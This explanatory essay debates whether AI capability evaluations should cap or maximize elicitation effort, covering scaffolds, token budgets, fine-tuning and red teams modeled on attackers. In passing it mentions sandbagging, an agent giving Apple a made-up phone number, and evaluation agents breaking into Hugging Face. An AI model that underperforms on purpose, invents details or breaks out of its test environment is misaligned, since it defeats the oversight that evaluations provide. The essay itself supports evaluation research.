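# Whether elicitation effort should be capped or maximized in capability evaluations

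## What elicitation is and why its amount is disputed

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, such as write working software, answer questions about virology, or break into a computer network. Evaluators use separate propensity tests to measure what the model tends to do when people use it. The models are mostly large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, which read and write text and can also operate other software. The evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, a program or a person grades the results, and the model gets a score, usually the share of tasks it solved.

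A model's score on a capability evaluation depends partly on how hard the evaluator worked to get a good performance out of the model, which is called elicitation. Some evaluators fix the amount of elicitation so that they can compare scores and attribute them to the model. Others do as much as they can so that the score shows what a determined user could get.

### Testing for dangerous abilities before release

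Many capability tests help with ordinary purchasing decisions, such as a company choosing the coding assistant that writes better code. The sharper arguments concern tests for abilities that could do serious harm in the wrong hands, chiefly in hacking and in biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-5.5 (the safety document a developer publishes alongside a model) that it ran a full suite of safety evaluations before release, with targeted testing of advanced cybersecurity and biology capabilities. According to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), OpenAI also previewed the GPT-5.6 models' capabilities to the US government before launch and, at the government's request, released them at first only to a small group of partners.

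Governments also test models. Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, took on the job of assessing new models before and after deployment. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. NIST (2026) describes CAISI's national security work as a search for "dual-use" capabilities, which have both peaceful and harmful uses, in the cyber, chemical and biological domains. The two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found it behind the leading closed American models on cyber capability. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for complying with the EU's AI Act, commits signatories to a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market.

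The timing matters because release is hard to undo. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, anyone can copy them and the developer cannot recall the copies. Even when users reach the model only through the developer's servers, safeguards take time to build. Developers and regulators therefore set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Signatories of the European code, for example, define tiers of risk in advance and describe the safeguards each tier would require. A score above a threshold can delay a launch, while a score that falls below it only because the test was weak can lead to the release of a dangerous model with inadequate safeguards.

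### The four parts of elicitation

Full elicitation is work done after training to draw out a model's best performance on a task. Official definitions differ on how far elicitation should go. The glossary of the European Commission's code ties it to measuring "the full range" of what a model can likely attain. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins nine countries and the EU, uses a looser definition in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide defines elicitation as bringing out the model's abilities to whatever level suits what the evaluator wants to measure, which "does not always mean" looking for the upper bound.

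The techniques fall into four groups, and a harmless invented task can show what each one does. A town library has twelve years of lending records in 144 monthly spreadsheets, and the column names changed twice during that time. The model has to report which of the eight branches had the largest drop in children's loans from the first year to the last, and the size of that drop, so its answer is either right or wrong.

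The easiest place to start is the prompt, the text that gives the model its instructions. "Which branch declined most?" encourages the model to guess, perhaps about the wrong quantity, because it doesn't mention the children. A better prompt specifies the exact quantity, notes that the column names changed, and includes instructions to write a plan first and check the result before answering.

The next elicitation methods are tools and scaffolds. With only a chat window, the model cannot open 144 files. With a command line and the programming language Python, it can write a short program that reads them all. The scaffold, which some researchers call a "harness", is the software around the model that makes this possible. It passes the model's commands to the computer, returns the output, and keeps notes when the record grows too long to read at once, repeating this process until the model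 submits an answer. When the program crashes on the first renamed column, the scaffold returns the error message and the model repairs its code. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists more elaborate versions, in which several copies of the model criticize one another's work.

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while working on a task, rather than during training. Evaluators usually measure it in tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes, each often a short word or part of a longer one. A token budget is the most tokens the model may use on one attempt. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) count what the model reads, what it writes and its reasoning. Suppose the budget for the library task is 100,000 tokens. The model spends most of them looking through files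 and working out what the column names mean, so the run stops with five years of records left and the grader marks it as a failure. With two million tokens, the same model finishes, notices that one branch's total looks odd, and corrects it. McFadyen and colleagues compare a tight budget to testing a human expert under severe time pressure.

The evaluator can also use the extra tokens to run ten separate attempts and keep the most common answer. OpenAI already offers this kind of parallel effort in GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 with a setting that uses parallel compute. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as a strong proxy for Pro's, and tests Pro separately in certain cases.

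Fine-tuning is further training on a fairly small set of examples, and it is the only one of the four methods that changes the model itself. Suppose the model handles four branches properly and then suggests that the librarian do the other four the same way. METR (2024), an American non-profit that tests AI models, lists such "laziness" alongside ethical refusals as a spurious failure. Spurious failures can change a score a great deal but have little to do with underlying ability, and they can be fixed with a small amount of training or a better scaffold. The evaluator therefore trains the model on a few hundred other office jobs carried through to the end, after which it does all eight branches. The evaluator keeps the library's own files out of the training examples so as not to teach the model the answer.

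If the model still cannot match up the renamed columns, it may lack the ability, or nobody may have found the right approach yet. The two cases look the same from the outside. METR uses the word "real" only for failures with no obvious fix, and acknowledges that its sorting of failures is based on experience and had not yet been tested experimentally.

The elicitation gap is the difference between the score an evaluator obtained and the score that more or better elicitation would have obtained. Evaluators can see the gap only afterwards, when somebody gets more out of the same model, and even then they see only part of it. The gap can be large. The AI Security Institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

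### One model on both sides of a threshold

Suppose a hypothetical developer requires stronger safeguards before releasing any model that solves at least half of a set of 40 hacking exercises. One team runs the standard test that it uses for every model. A second team starts with the same set-up but keeps improving it.

| Set-up | Exercises solved | Share | Stronger safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
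| Standard prompt, simple scaffold, 1 million tokens | 14 of 40 | 35% | No |
| Prompt rewritten for this model | 16 of 40 | 40% | No |
| Better scaffold added | 19 of 40 | 47.5% | No |
| Budget raised to 20 million tokens | 24 of 40 | 60% | Yes |

The model is the same in every row. The first team reports 35%, the second reports 60%, and both are right about what they measured. The first team's result has an elicitation gap of at least 25 points compared with the last row. The second team's result may well have a gap too, since that team never tried fine-tuning.

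*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) says that the result of a test that tries to provoke harmful behavior depends on the model, the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed attack and how the evaluator samples the model's answers. Changing any of the last four changes the result even if the model stays the same. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI, says that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration."

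Differences this large occur with real models. One common measure of capability is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that one recent model's horizon on cyber tasks, at an 80% success rate, was about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about four hours with 50 million. If a regulator set a threshold of two hours, the model would fall below it with the smaller budget and above it with the larger one.

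### Capping and maximizing

People who cap the effort want to measure the model's own competence. They fix the prompts, tools, fine-tuning and compute in advance at a stated level and hold every model to it, so that they can attribute differences in scores to the models. Otherwise, scores can differ because of the setup. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standardized scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. The scores of six leading models, all on the standardized scaffold, spanned only 4.9 points. Changing the scaffold therefore moved one model's score by about twice the gap between the best and worst of the six. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also notes that a scaffold with extensive task-specific support may contribute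 part of the solution. An evaluator who gives the library model a ready-made script for matching the old column names to the new has done the hard part of the task. A modest fixed test also costs less and is easier for others to repeat, which matters a lot to small outside evaluators.

People who favor maximizing elicitation effort want to know roughly the most that a determined person could extract from a model, because an attacker has no reason to stop at the evaluator's token budget. METR gives three reasons for enhancing a model before testing it. Someone may steal or download the model and fine-tune it. Users of a widely available model will try many prompts and tools, and it is hard to limit what they might find. The developer could also have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping the ability, a form of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) that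 active elicitation makes harder. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) also put the typical compute bill for a safety evaluation below $100 and note that a dedicated state actor could easily spend $10 million running a model. Brown, in the conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, calls for safety frameworks that account for realistic high-compute use. Extra effort still does not make the result a true maximum. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes that the worst behavior a test finds is typically only a lower bound on the worst the model could do.

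Both approaches have weaknesses. A fixed set-up can favor one model over another, because a prompt that suits one may hinder the other. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a badly fitting prompt reveals little about what a model could do with a good one. Zhang and colleagues endorse a locked scaffold as one valid method but concede that any standard scaffold contains design choices that interact with the model. A maximized score depends on the evaluator's skill and budget, so scores from different evaluators are hard to compare. It can also be too high, because an evaluator who keeps adjusting the set-up against the same tasks will end up with one that fits those tasks and little else. The Network therefore tells evaluators to keep the final test items separate from the ones they tune on.

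The network says the purpose of a test should decide how strictly to standardize it. That seems right, but it doesn't settle much in practice. When a developer publishes a score from a test built for comparison, readers can take it as reassurance about danger. Many evaluators can't afford to run both kinds of test. They also have few established practices to follow. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on draft guidance in early 2026, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge."

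An evaluator therefore has to decide first whether the score is meant as a comparison or a bound. If it is a bound, the evaluator must then decide whose efforts the test should match, since a teenager and a state agency would get very different results from the same model. That decision guides the compute budget, then the choice of prompts, tools and scaffold, and then whether to fine-tune. After that, the evaluator has to check for sandbagging, decide when to stop, and choose a safety margin, which is an allowance added to the score for capability the test may have missed. Readers of the published result have to assess the same choices from the write-up and judge whether the evaluator tried hard enough.

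## Deciding what the score has to show

The hypothetical developer with 40 hacking exercises got two scores for one model, 35% and 60%. Which score matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone choosing between two models wants a fair comparison. A researcher plotting progress wants this year's score to be comparable with last year's, a company wants to know how the model will perform in its own offices, and a regulator wants to know whether anybody could use it to do serious damage. Zhang and colleagues object that readers already treat a single score on a benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a standard way of grading) as a fact about the model, a sign of the field's progress and a guide to deployment, and that these readings are incompatible. Comparing the score with a safety threshold adds a fourth reading.

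### How much effort each use needs

Comparing models calls for a moderate amount of elicitation, applied equally. The ranking otherwise depends on which model copes best with a poor prompt, if there is too little elicitation, or on which model the evaluator worked hardest on, if there is too much. Even when every model gets the same scaffold, results from a single scaffold can mislead. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how far different scaffolds agree on the ranking of the same models on the same tasks (a figure near 1 means close agreement). Agreement was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web. Both estimates are rough (the lower one could plausibly be anywhere from 0.004 to 0.577), but on a benchmark like OnlineMind2Web, changing the scaffold can change which model seems best. The paper therefore recommends using several scaffolds to judge a model, and the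 actual product's scaffold to judge a product.

Tracking progress requires a set-up that stays the same from year to year. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of scaffold design, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8% in software engineering with a simple scaffold called mini-SWE-agent, and the later Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with the same scaffold. The 24-point gain therefore comes from the models. But an old scaffold may suit new models badly, and a token budget that was generous two years ago may now cut a model off before it finishes. Measuring the progress of AI as a whole, scaffolds included, requires a separate series in which each year's models get that year's best set-up.

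An evaluator who wants to predict ordinary use should give the model about as much help as ordinary users do. With less help, the forecast will be too low. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) matches models to jobs by their cognitive strengths, but acknowledges that its profiles describe models in isolation, whereas companies increasingly use agents (models running in scaffolds) whose memory and tools make up for the model's weaknesses. Heavy tuning makes the forecast too high, since most office workers won't rewrite a prompt 30 times. The score should show the average result and how often the model fails, because a company has to deal with the failures.

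Ruling out danger is different because one success may be enough to cause harm. The evaluator needs to put in at least as much effort as the people who might misuse the model, which can be a lot.

### The case for capping

Comparability is the argument that evaluators make most often. Zhang and colleagues cite a leaderboard on which changing the scaffold moved a single model's score by up to nearly 48 points, while papers routinely present differences of 2 to 4 points as meaningful advances. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a controlled comparison on a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, warns that readers could easily credit a model with a difference that comes from its scaffold. Developers have an incentive to encourage this mistake. The survey of scaffold design found that vendors' reported scores for their own models consistently beat the best open-source results, by 2 to 4% for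 Claude and Gemini models of the same generation, and attributed the advantage to prompts, compute and the selection of answers.

A fixed test is also easier to repeat. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models through 15 customer-service tasks and changed only the setting that selects the scaffold. GPT-4o went from 10 tasks solved to 6. More worryingly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 11 tasks in one run and 13 in another with exactly the same configuration. When chance alone can move a score that much, an evaluator who tries ten set-ups and publishes the best result is partly publishing a lucky run. Maximized elicitation has this problem unless the evaluator runs the winning set-up again on fresh tasks.

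Cost is another constraint. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent about $20,000 on a single experiment in which copies of Claude wrote a C compiler, which is too expensive to repeat hundreds of times. A cheap standard test need not lower the score much. Mini-SWE-agent is about 100 lines of code, and it scored 76.8% with Opus 4.5, less than a point below the 77.6% that the same model reached in OpenHands, a far more elaborate scaffold. But that result comes from one kind of task, and the GAIA comparison found no sign that stronger models depend less on their scaffolds. On GAIA's harder questions, Opus was the Anthropic model most sensitive to the choice of scaffold.

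The last argument for capping is that part of a score may be due to the person who built the scaffold. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) provides terms for this, separating what a system has stored from "assistance," a change in the input that lets the system reach a target with less work. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) proposes testing each system with full scaffolds, with weaker ones and with none. It would count a system that gets 90% with a badly designed scaffold and 45% without one as having shown 45% capability plus 45 points of dependence on the scaffold.

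The subtraction is less neat than it looks, because choosing when to use a tool and using it properly are abilities too. An accountant who does worse without a spreadsheet isn't necessarily a bad accountant. The proposal does work well as a check for fragility. If a system's whole pattern of strengths and weaknesses changes when the scaffold is removed, the first score was a poor guide to what the system would do anywhere else.

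### GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and the clock

Equal treatment is easiest to get wrong with compute, because letting each model do its best sounds fair. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, showed in June 2026 that scoring the company's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 each at its own maximum hid the difference between them.

Suppose, for example, that an older model needs ten million tokens to solve 80% of a set of problems, and its successor needs one million. At their maximum both score 80%, so a table with one number per model shows no progress. At one million tokens each, the older model might score 50%, while the newer one still scores 80%. Most users would immediately notice that the newer model is ten times cheaper to run at the same standard. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI says that the model understands the task earlier than its predecessors and asks for less guidance, which is consistent with this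 pattern.

Brown compares such testing with timed human exams. Two students who would both get full marks with a week to work may do very differently in three hours, and the exam is meant to measure that difference. But the comparison can also support the other side. A bank that wants to know whether burglars can open its vault learns little from a ten-minute trial if the burglars will have the whole weekend.

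Brown's example supports a cap on compute for comparing models, but not for ruling out danger. In his conference talk, Brown argues that single numbers obscure trends in both capability and safety, and proposes that evaluators publish capability curves, which plot the score against the test-time compute allowed. Readers can use the curves to compare two models at the same budget. If they are worried about misuse, they can also check whether a curve is still rising at the high-compute end, as the AI Security Institute did in its budget experiments. A curve costs more than a single score because it requires those high-compute runs, but it removes much of the disagreement over which budget is the right one.

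An evaluator who reports a curve still has to choose the prompt, the tools and the scaffold. For these choices, people who cap effort often appeal to a different aim. They say they want to measure the model's intrinsic competence, meaning what it can do without the evaluator's contribution.

### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced a similar idea in the 1960s when he distinguished competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, what the speaker does with that knowledge on a given day. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate "swim," and one who gets lost in a very long sentence is limited by memory rather than by knowledge of grammar.

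*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the distinction to machines, using a method from research on infants and animals. Babies drop their toys without seeming to expect them to fall, which could reflect either ignorance of gravity or poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed babies puppet shows instead, the babies stared longer at objects that floated in mid-air than at objects resting on a surface, so they did know something about falling. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers never learn to speak, possibly because of the shape of their throats. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which confirmed that the failure was not just due to anatomy.

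Both experiments worked because the researchers adapted the test to the creature. This is a problem for the view that a uniform set-up is the way to measure competence, because a mind can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, and those reasons differ from one mind to another.

Test conditions can also hide what a language model can do. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers asked models which of two sentences was better English. The models often did worse on that question than when the researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two sentences. Answering a question about grammar was an extra task on top of knowing the grammar. In another case, people had beaten models at long nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback.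 When another researcher added a few worked examples to the prompt, the models matched or beat the people.

Too little computation can also hide an ability. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that repeats an internal processing step as many times as the researchers allow. It had to fill the blank in a sentence about someone who tried to make lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, but had to get larger jars because the ____ "were too big." After a few steps the model favored "jars," but with more steps it switched to "glow sticks," the correct answer. They conclude that failure on a small budget of reasoning tokens is not reliable evidence that a model lacks the competence.

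In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) give the most careful definition of a capability. Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed whenever it "tried." They put "tried" in quotation marks because they don't assume that a model has intentions. More exactly, there must be some background conditions, such as a prompt and a way of choosing the model's words, under which the model's output is right across many relevant questions whenever aiming at the task is the best explanation of that output.

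Their test for trying is to change the question and see whether the answer changes when it should. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever comes next, and then asks for 23 plus 34. The model answers 57, which is correct, but it hasn't added the numbers. The evaluator then changes 23 to 24. A model that was adding would answer 58, but this one still answers 57. The evaluator also makes a change that shouldn't matter, such as writing "plus" for the plus sign, and checks that the answer stays the same. The same method catches a model that has memorized a benchmark, because that model fails when the evaluator swaps in unseen questions.

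Two parts of this definition support opposite sides of the dispute over elicitation. "Some set of background conditions" supports maximizing, since an ability counts even if only one good prompt brings it out. Harding and Sharadin draw the same conclusion, arguing that a fair comparison finds the best conditions for each model separately, with prompts written for that model if they help. The condition about trying supports capping, because it rules out a prompt that gives the model the answer. It is less useful against a scaffold that does part of a long task, because the model is clearly trying and the open question is how much of the work it did.

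### Whether any score is free of its setting

Even with the scaffold removed, a score doesn't measure the model alone, as Harding and Sharadin explain. At its core, a language model is a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens and assigns a number to every token that could come next. To produce text, it also needs software that cuts text into tokens and a rule for picking one token based on those numbers. Changing either of these can change the score. One group considerably improved models' results on a set of abstract puzzles just by cutting the input into tokens differently.

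Harding and Sharadin count such parts as background conditions but admit that the choice is largely conventional, since whatever every evaluation holds fixed may as well count as part of the model. They say it makes sense to treat a model with a complicated enough scaffold as a new model, and they treat fine-tuning as producing a new model too. But if a very small amount of fine-tuning brings out an ability, they consider this indirect evidence that the original model had it.

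Several researchers therefore interpret scores only relative to the settings that produced them. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines capability as what a system can do "under a stated evaluation protocol." *From Grind to Grasp* defines it as the targets a system can reach within given work budgets and input limits. The GAIA comparison describes scores from a single scaffold as estimates that depend on that scaffold, not properties of the model.

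Scores may still reflect an underlying capability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) takes its account of capability from psychological testing, where an ability is a hidden property that explains and predicts success across many tasks. Testers use item response theory, a statistical method where the chance of a right answer rises with the person's ability and falls with the question's difficulty, and they estimate both from many answers. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, make the related point that a score is always an inference. Anyone who treats it as evidence of capability already has a theory of what capability means, usually an unwritten one.

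On this view, a model can have an underlying ability even though every test of it happens in some setting, much as a person has a certain strength even though every lift happens in some gym. But estimating that ability requires results from several settings, and a single capped test covers only one. The claim that capping reveals intrinsic competence is the weakest part of the case for capping. Even without that claim, a capped score is useful because it offers a comparison under stated conditions that other people can repeat.

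### The case for maximizing

The main argument for maximizing elicitation effort is that missing a danger could be much worse than raising a false alarm. A false alarm delays a launch and adds safeguards that nobody needed, while a missed danger could lead to a successful attack on a hospital network, or worse. Suppose a false alarm costs $20 million, a missed danger costs $2 billion, and safeguards would prevent the harm. Then the safeguards are worth adding whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above about 1%. These figures are invented, but any figures so lopsided give a similar answer. A light test can't bring the estimated chance down to 1%, because an evaluator who sees a model fail at a task after an afternoon's effort learns very little about what it would do after someone else had worked on it for six months.

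False alarms hold back useful products, including tools that defenders would use against the same attackers, and a threshold that every model crosses no longer separates dangerous models from safe ones. But a false alarm delays the developer's product, while a missed danger leaves the public to suffer the attack. Developers therefore have a reason to prefer the lighter test, so everyone else should check which one they used.

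Missing a capability in an evaluation can become a more serious mistake over time. Nobody can recall published weights, so a model that is harmless with the techniques available at release must also stay harmless with later ones. In 2022, about two years after users first had large language models, researchers found that telling a model to think step by step made it much better at multi-step reasoning problems. The models already had this ability, but no amount of testing with direct questions would have shown it.

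Tom Davidson and colleagues tried to measure such discoveries in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023). Improvements on different tasks are hard to compare, so they expressed each one in a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement without the technique. Say a model scores 40% on a test and a better scaffold lifts it to 50%. If a similar model without the scaffold would need eight times the training compute to reach 50%, the scaffold has a compute-equivalent gain of eight.

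Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain of more than five, and some more than 20. They were also cheap. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so many people who could never train a leading model could afford to improve one.

Davidson and colleagues estimated these figures from published results, without running experiments, and the same technique can produce a large gain on one benchmark and none on another. The figures are also dated, because developers have since built some of the techniques into their models. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, for instance, were trained to reason at length before answering, so telling such a model to think step by step adds much less. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply a 2026 model's training compute by 20 and treat the result as a measure of its unelicited capability. But new techniques have replaced the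 old ones, and *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* concludes that nobody should count on the elicitation gap shrinking as models improve.

### Best cases and averages

Kapoor and colleagues add that large samples are necessary only for measuring average performance, and that finding the limit of what an agent can do requires looking at its best case, with enough resources to get past incidental obstacles. An average can mislead. An agent that succeeds at a break-in 2% of the time looks harmless on a leaderboard, but an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

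In their alternative, which they call open-world evaluation, an agent attempts one or a few long, messy tasks in real conditions. People read the records closely and step in when something irrelevant blocks the agent. For their trial, they asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted everything in about 45 minutes. Apple approved the app ten days later.

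People stepped in five times. Apple's rules or a software crash caused four of these interventions, and the fifth came when the agent couldn't find login details that it already had. An ordinary benchmark might have recorded a failure at any of the five. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and repeatedly checking whether Apple had replied cost roughly $975 more. The records also showed that the agent had given Apple a made-up phone number, which a pass mark would have hidden.

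This makes a good early warning. If one agent can get an app through review for $25, app stores should expect a lot of spam, and Kapoor and colleagues told Apple four weeks before they told the public. The method is poor for most other purposes, as they admit. They can't use it to rank models, because two runs of one agent may differ more than two agents do. Other groups can't reproduce the runs exactly, and human help makes it hard to tell who did the work. One success also doesn't establish that the agent would succeed again, so they recommend reporting the success rate for a given budget alongside the best case, which would restore some of the benefits of capping.

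High-effort tests also carry risks. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### The lower-bound objection

Critics of maximizing can point out that the best result found is still only a lower bound on what the model can do. Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, an evaluator can prove that a model has an ability by finding one set of conditions in which it reliably succeeds. To prove that the model lacks the ability, the evaluator would have to show that no such conditions exist, and nobody can try them all. Critics can then ask why anyone should give up comparability and spend 20 times as much for a score that still isn't enough to certify safety.

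One answer is that a capped score is also a lower bound, and usually a lower one. If the true limit for the hypothetical hacking model is 70%, then 60% is a much better estimate than 35%. Maximizing can also show that a model exceeds a threshold, though not that it falls below one. Once the second team scored above 50%, the developer knew that the model needed stronger safeguards, and no later discovery could change that.

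The reply holds only if the 60% is a lower bound on what the model can do, and it may not be. Lucky runs, memorized answers and a scaffold that does the hard part can all inflate a score beyond the model's ability. Evaluators who maximize elicitation therefore need the controls that those who cap it already insist on, such as fresh test items and repeated runs.

Failure is harder to interpret, but it is stronger evidence when more effort went into avoiding it. Nim's failure to learn grammar meant more than an ordinary chimpanzee's silence because his teachers had first removed the most obvious obstacle. Similarly, a model that still fails after a skilled team has improved its prompts, tools and budget is more likely to lack the capability than one that failed a standard test, especially if the last few improvements did not raise its score. This still is not proof, so a safety margin has to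 cover the remaining uncertainty.

The critic's standard, knowing the most that anyone could ever get out of a model, is also more than most decisions require. A developer needs to know what the people likely to misuse the model could get out of it with their money, skill and time before better defenses arrive. An evaluator can at least try to match those people's efforts, provided that somebody has first said who they are.

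## Matching the effort to the people who might misuse the model

Matching the effort of likely attackers is a middle position between capping and maximizing. It still caps elicitation effort, but bases the cap on the attackers' resources. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, defines elicitation in roughly this way, as finding the score that a model would reach with an amount of fine-tuning, prompting or extra compute "comparable to what a motivated bad actor would carry out."

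Supporters of this position disagree about whether to equal the attacker's effort or exceed it. The DeepMind paper calls exceeding it "likely too conservative" and a poor use of effort, but says the right amount is an open question. Evaluators can only estimate how hard an attacker will try, and if they aim to equal that effort, they will fall short whenever the estimate is too low. A score meant as an upper bound therefore needs some excess effort, which takes little work when the attacker is an amateur but far more when it is a government.

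### A red team in place of the attacker

The clearest account of how to do this is *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research. It uses the term human-bounding elicitation for a procedure that puts an upper limit on what a human adversary could get out of a model by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning it. A developer can't test the model with real terrorists, so it hires a red team to play the attacker. If the red team is at least as capable as the attackers and still can't get the model to do something dangerous, the attackers probably can't either. The essay treats models that hide their own abilities as a separate problem.

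The term "red team" can cause confusion. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, criticizes using "red-teaming" and "capability elicitation" interchangeably. Many red teams try to get past a model's safeguards, but the red team in human-bounding elicitation tries to make the model as good as possible at a dangerous task. The DeepMind paper recommends giving such testers a model whose safeguards don't suppress its abilities.

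For the hypothetical hacking model, the developer would first choose a measure of harm, such as the number of hospital networks that attackers could break into with the model's help. It would then choose a safer task that resembles the harmful one, such as the 40 exercises, have the red team get the best score it can, and use that score to estimate the harm. Whether the elicitation was good enough would then depend on how the red team compares with the attackers.

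Redwood Research gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists. The team probably outnumbers the terrorists, and each contractor is probably more skilled than they are. The community of people who tinker with open-source AI is far more competent than 100 contractors. But when someone in that community publishes a better scaffold or fine-tuning method, the contractors can read about it as easily as the terrorists can, so the team can still match them.

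This approach is attractive partly because outsiders can check it. A regulator can ask how many people worked on the test, for how long, what they knew and how much compute they had. If 100 contractors work for three months, they put in 25 person-years, far more than a lone attacker is likely to.

### Where the comparison fails

The same 100 contractors have only about the headcount of one routine operation by a leading intelligence agency. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, sorts attackers into five levels. The fourth level is equivalent to about 100 experienced people working for a year with up to $10 million and state infrastructure, and the top cyber powers can run more than 100 such operations a year. The fifth level has 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion.

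Evaluators also can't fully know the abilities they are trying to match. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluators can likely outperform amateurs but might not match nation-states, whose full abilities are classified. For example, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) notes that a state might have a private database of software vulnerabilities. Fine-tuning on better examples can make a model better at hacking, so a red team that uses public examples may underestimate what the state could do. The paper suggests setting the capability threshold low enough to allow for this gap.

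Headcount is also a poor guide to skill. A hundred contractors who write excellent prompts may include nobody who has grown a virus, while one microbiologist would notice when the model got a step wrong and know what to ask next. The contractors may also be less determined than someone motivated by a cause.

The comparison is therefore convincing for lone attackers and small groups, provided that the red team has the right expertise and enough compute, but it is weak for states. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic acknowledged that even after extensive evaluations it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

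### Describing the attacker

To match an attacker's effort, an evaluator has to describe the attacker in some detail, and most developers don't. For a master's project at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) collected every description of an attacker in the safety policies of 12 AI developers. The most specific, from the start-up Magic, is of a malicious actor who has three months, $1 million of compute and the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate. Other policies use phrases such as "well-resourced" without specifying a budget, and those of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia don't describe an attacker.

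Vague descriptions of attackers let evaluators choose a convenient level of effort. Microsoft's policy says elicitation resources should be "extrapolated out to those available to actors" in the relevant threat models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave this policy 75% for matching elicitation to attackers, and asked for more detail on what resources it assumes attackers have and how much compute goes into fine-tuning. Evaluators must also decide how many attempts to allow, such as whether to count an exercise as solved if the model succeeds in any of five attempts or in any of 100. Zhang points out that the right number depends on how much time and money the attacker has.

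Zhang's taxonomy describes an attacker by skill with AI, knowledge of the harmful subject, organization, equipment, money and time. An attacker can be strong in some of these and weak in others. One of the two worked examples is a radicalized graduate student in microbiology who has months to spare and the use of a university laboratory, but less than $1,000 and little skill with AI. The other is a gang of five criminals who can build software around a model and have at least $50,000, but who know little about their target and want to be paid within a week. The student and the gang could both be described as "moderately capable," but they require different tests. The student already knows the biology, so the evaluator should test whether the model helps an expert plan and solve practical problems. For the gang, the evaluator should test whether the model speeds up research on a target and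 makes an attack possible with less expertise.

Evaluators also can't infer much about a group's budget from a label such as "terrorist". Zhang cites a study of 40 jihadist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in today's money. But the September 11 attacks cost about $900,000, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin program.

The AI Security Institute uses elicitation experiments to model different attackers in this way. It distinguishes them by their technical skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject, and their access to compute for expensive methods such as teams of agents. Subject knowledge helps them write prompts and judge the answers. An evaluator could therefore run the same exercises several times, first with simple prompts and a small budget, and later with a custom scaffold, fine-tuning and a large budget.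 The results would show roughly which attackers the model could help.

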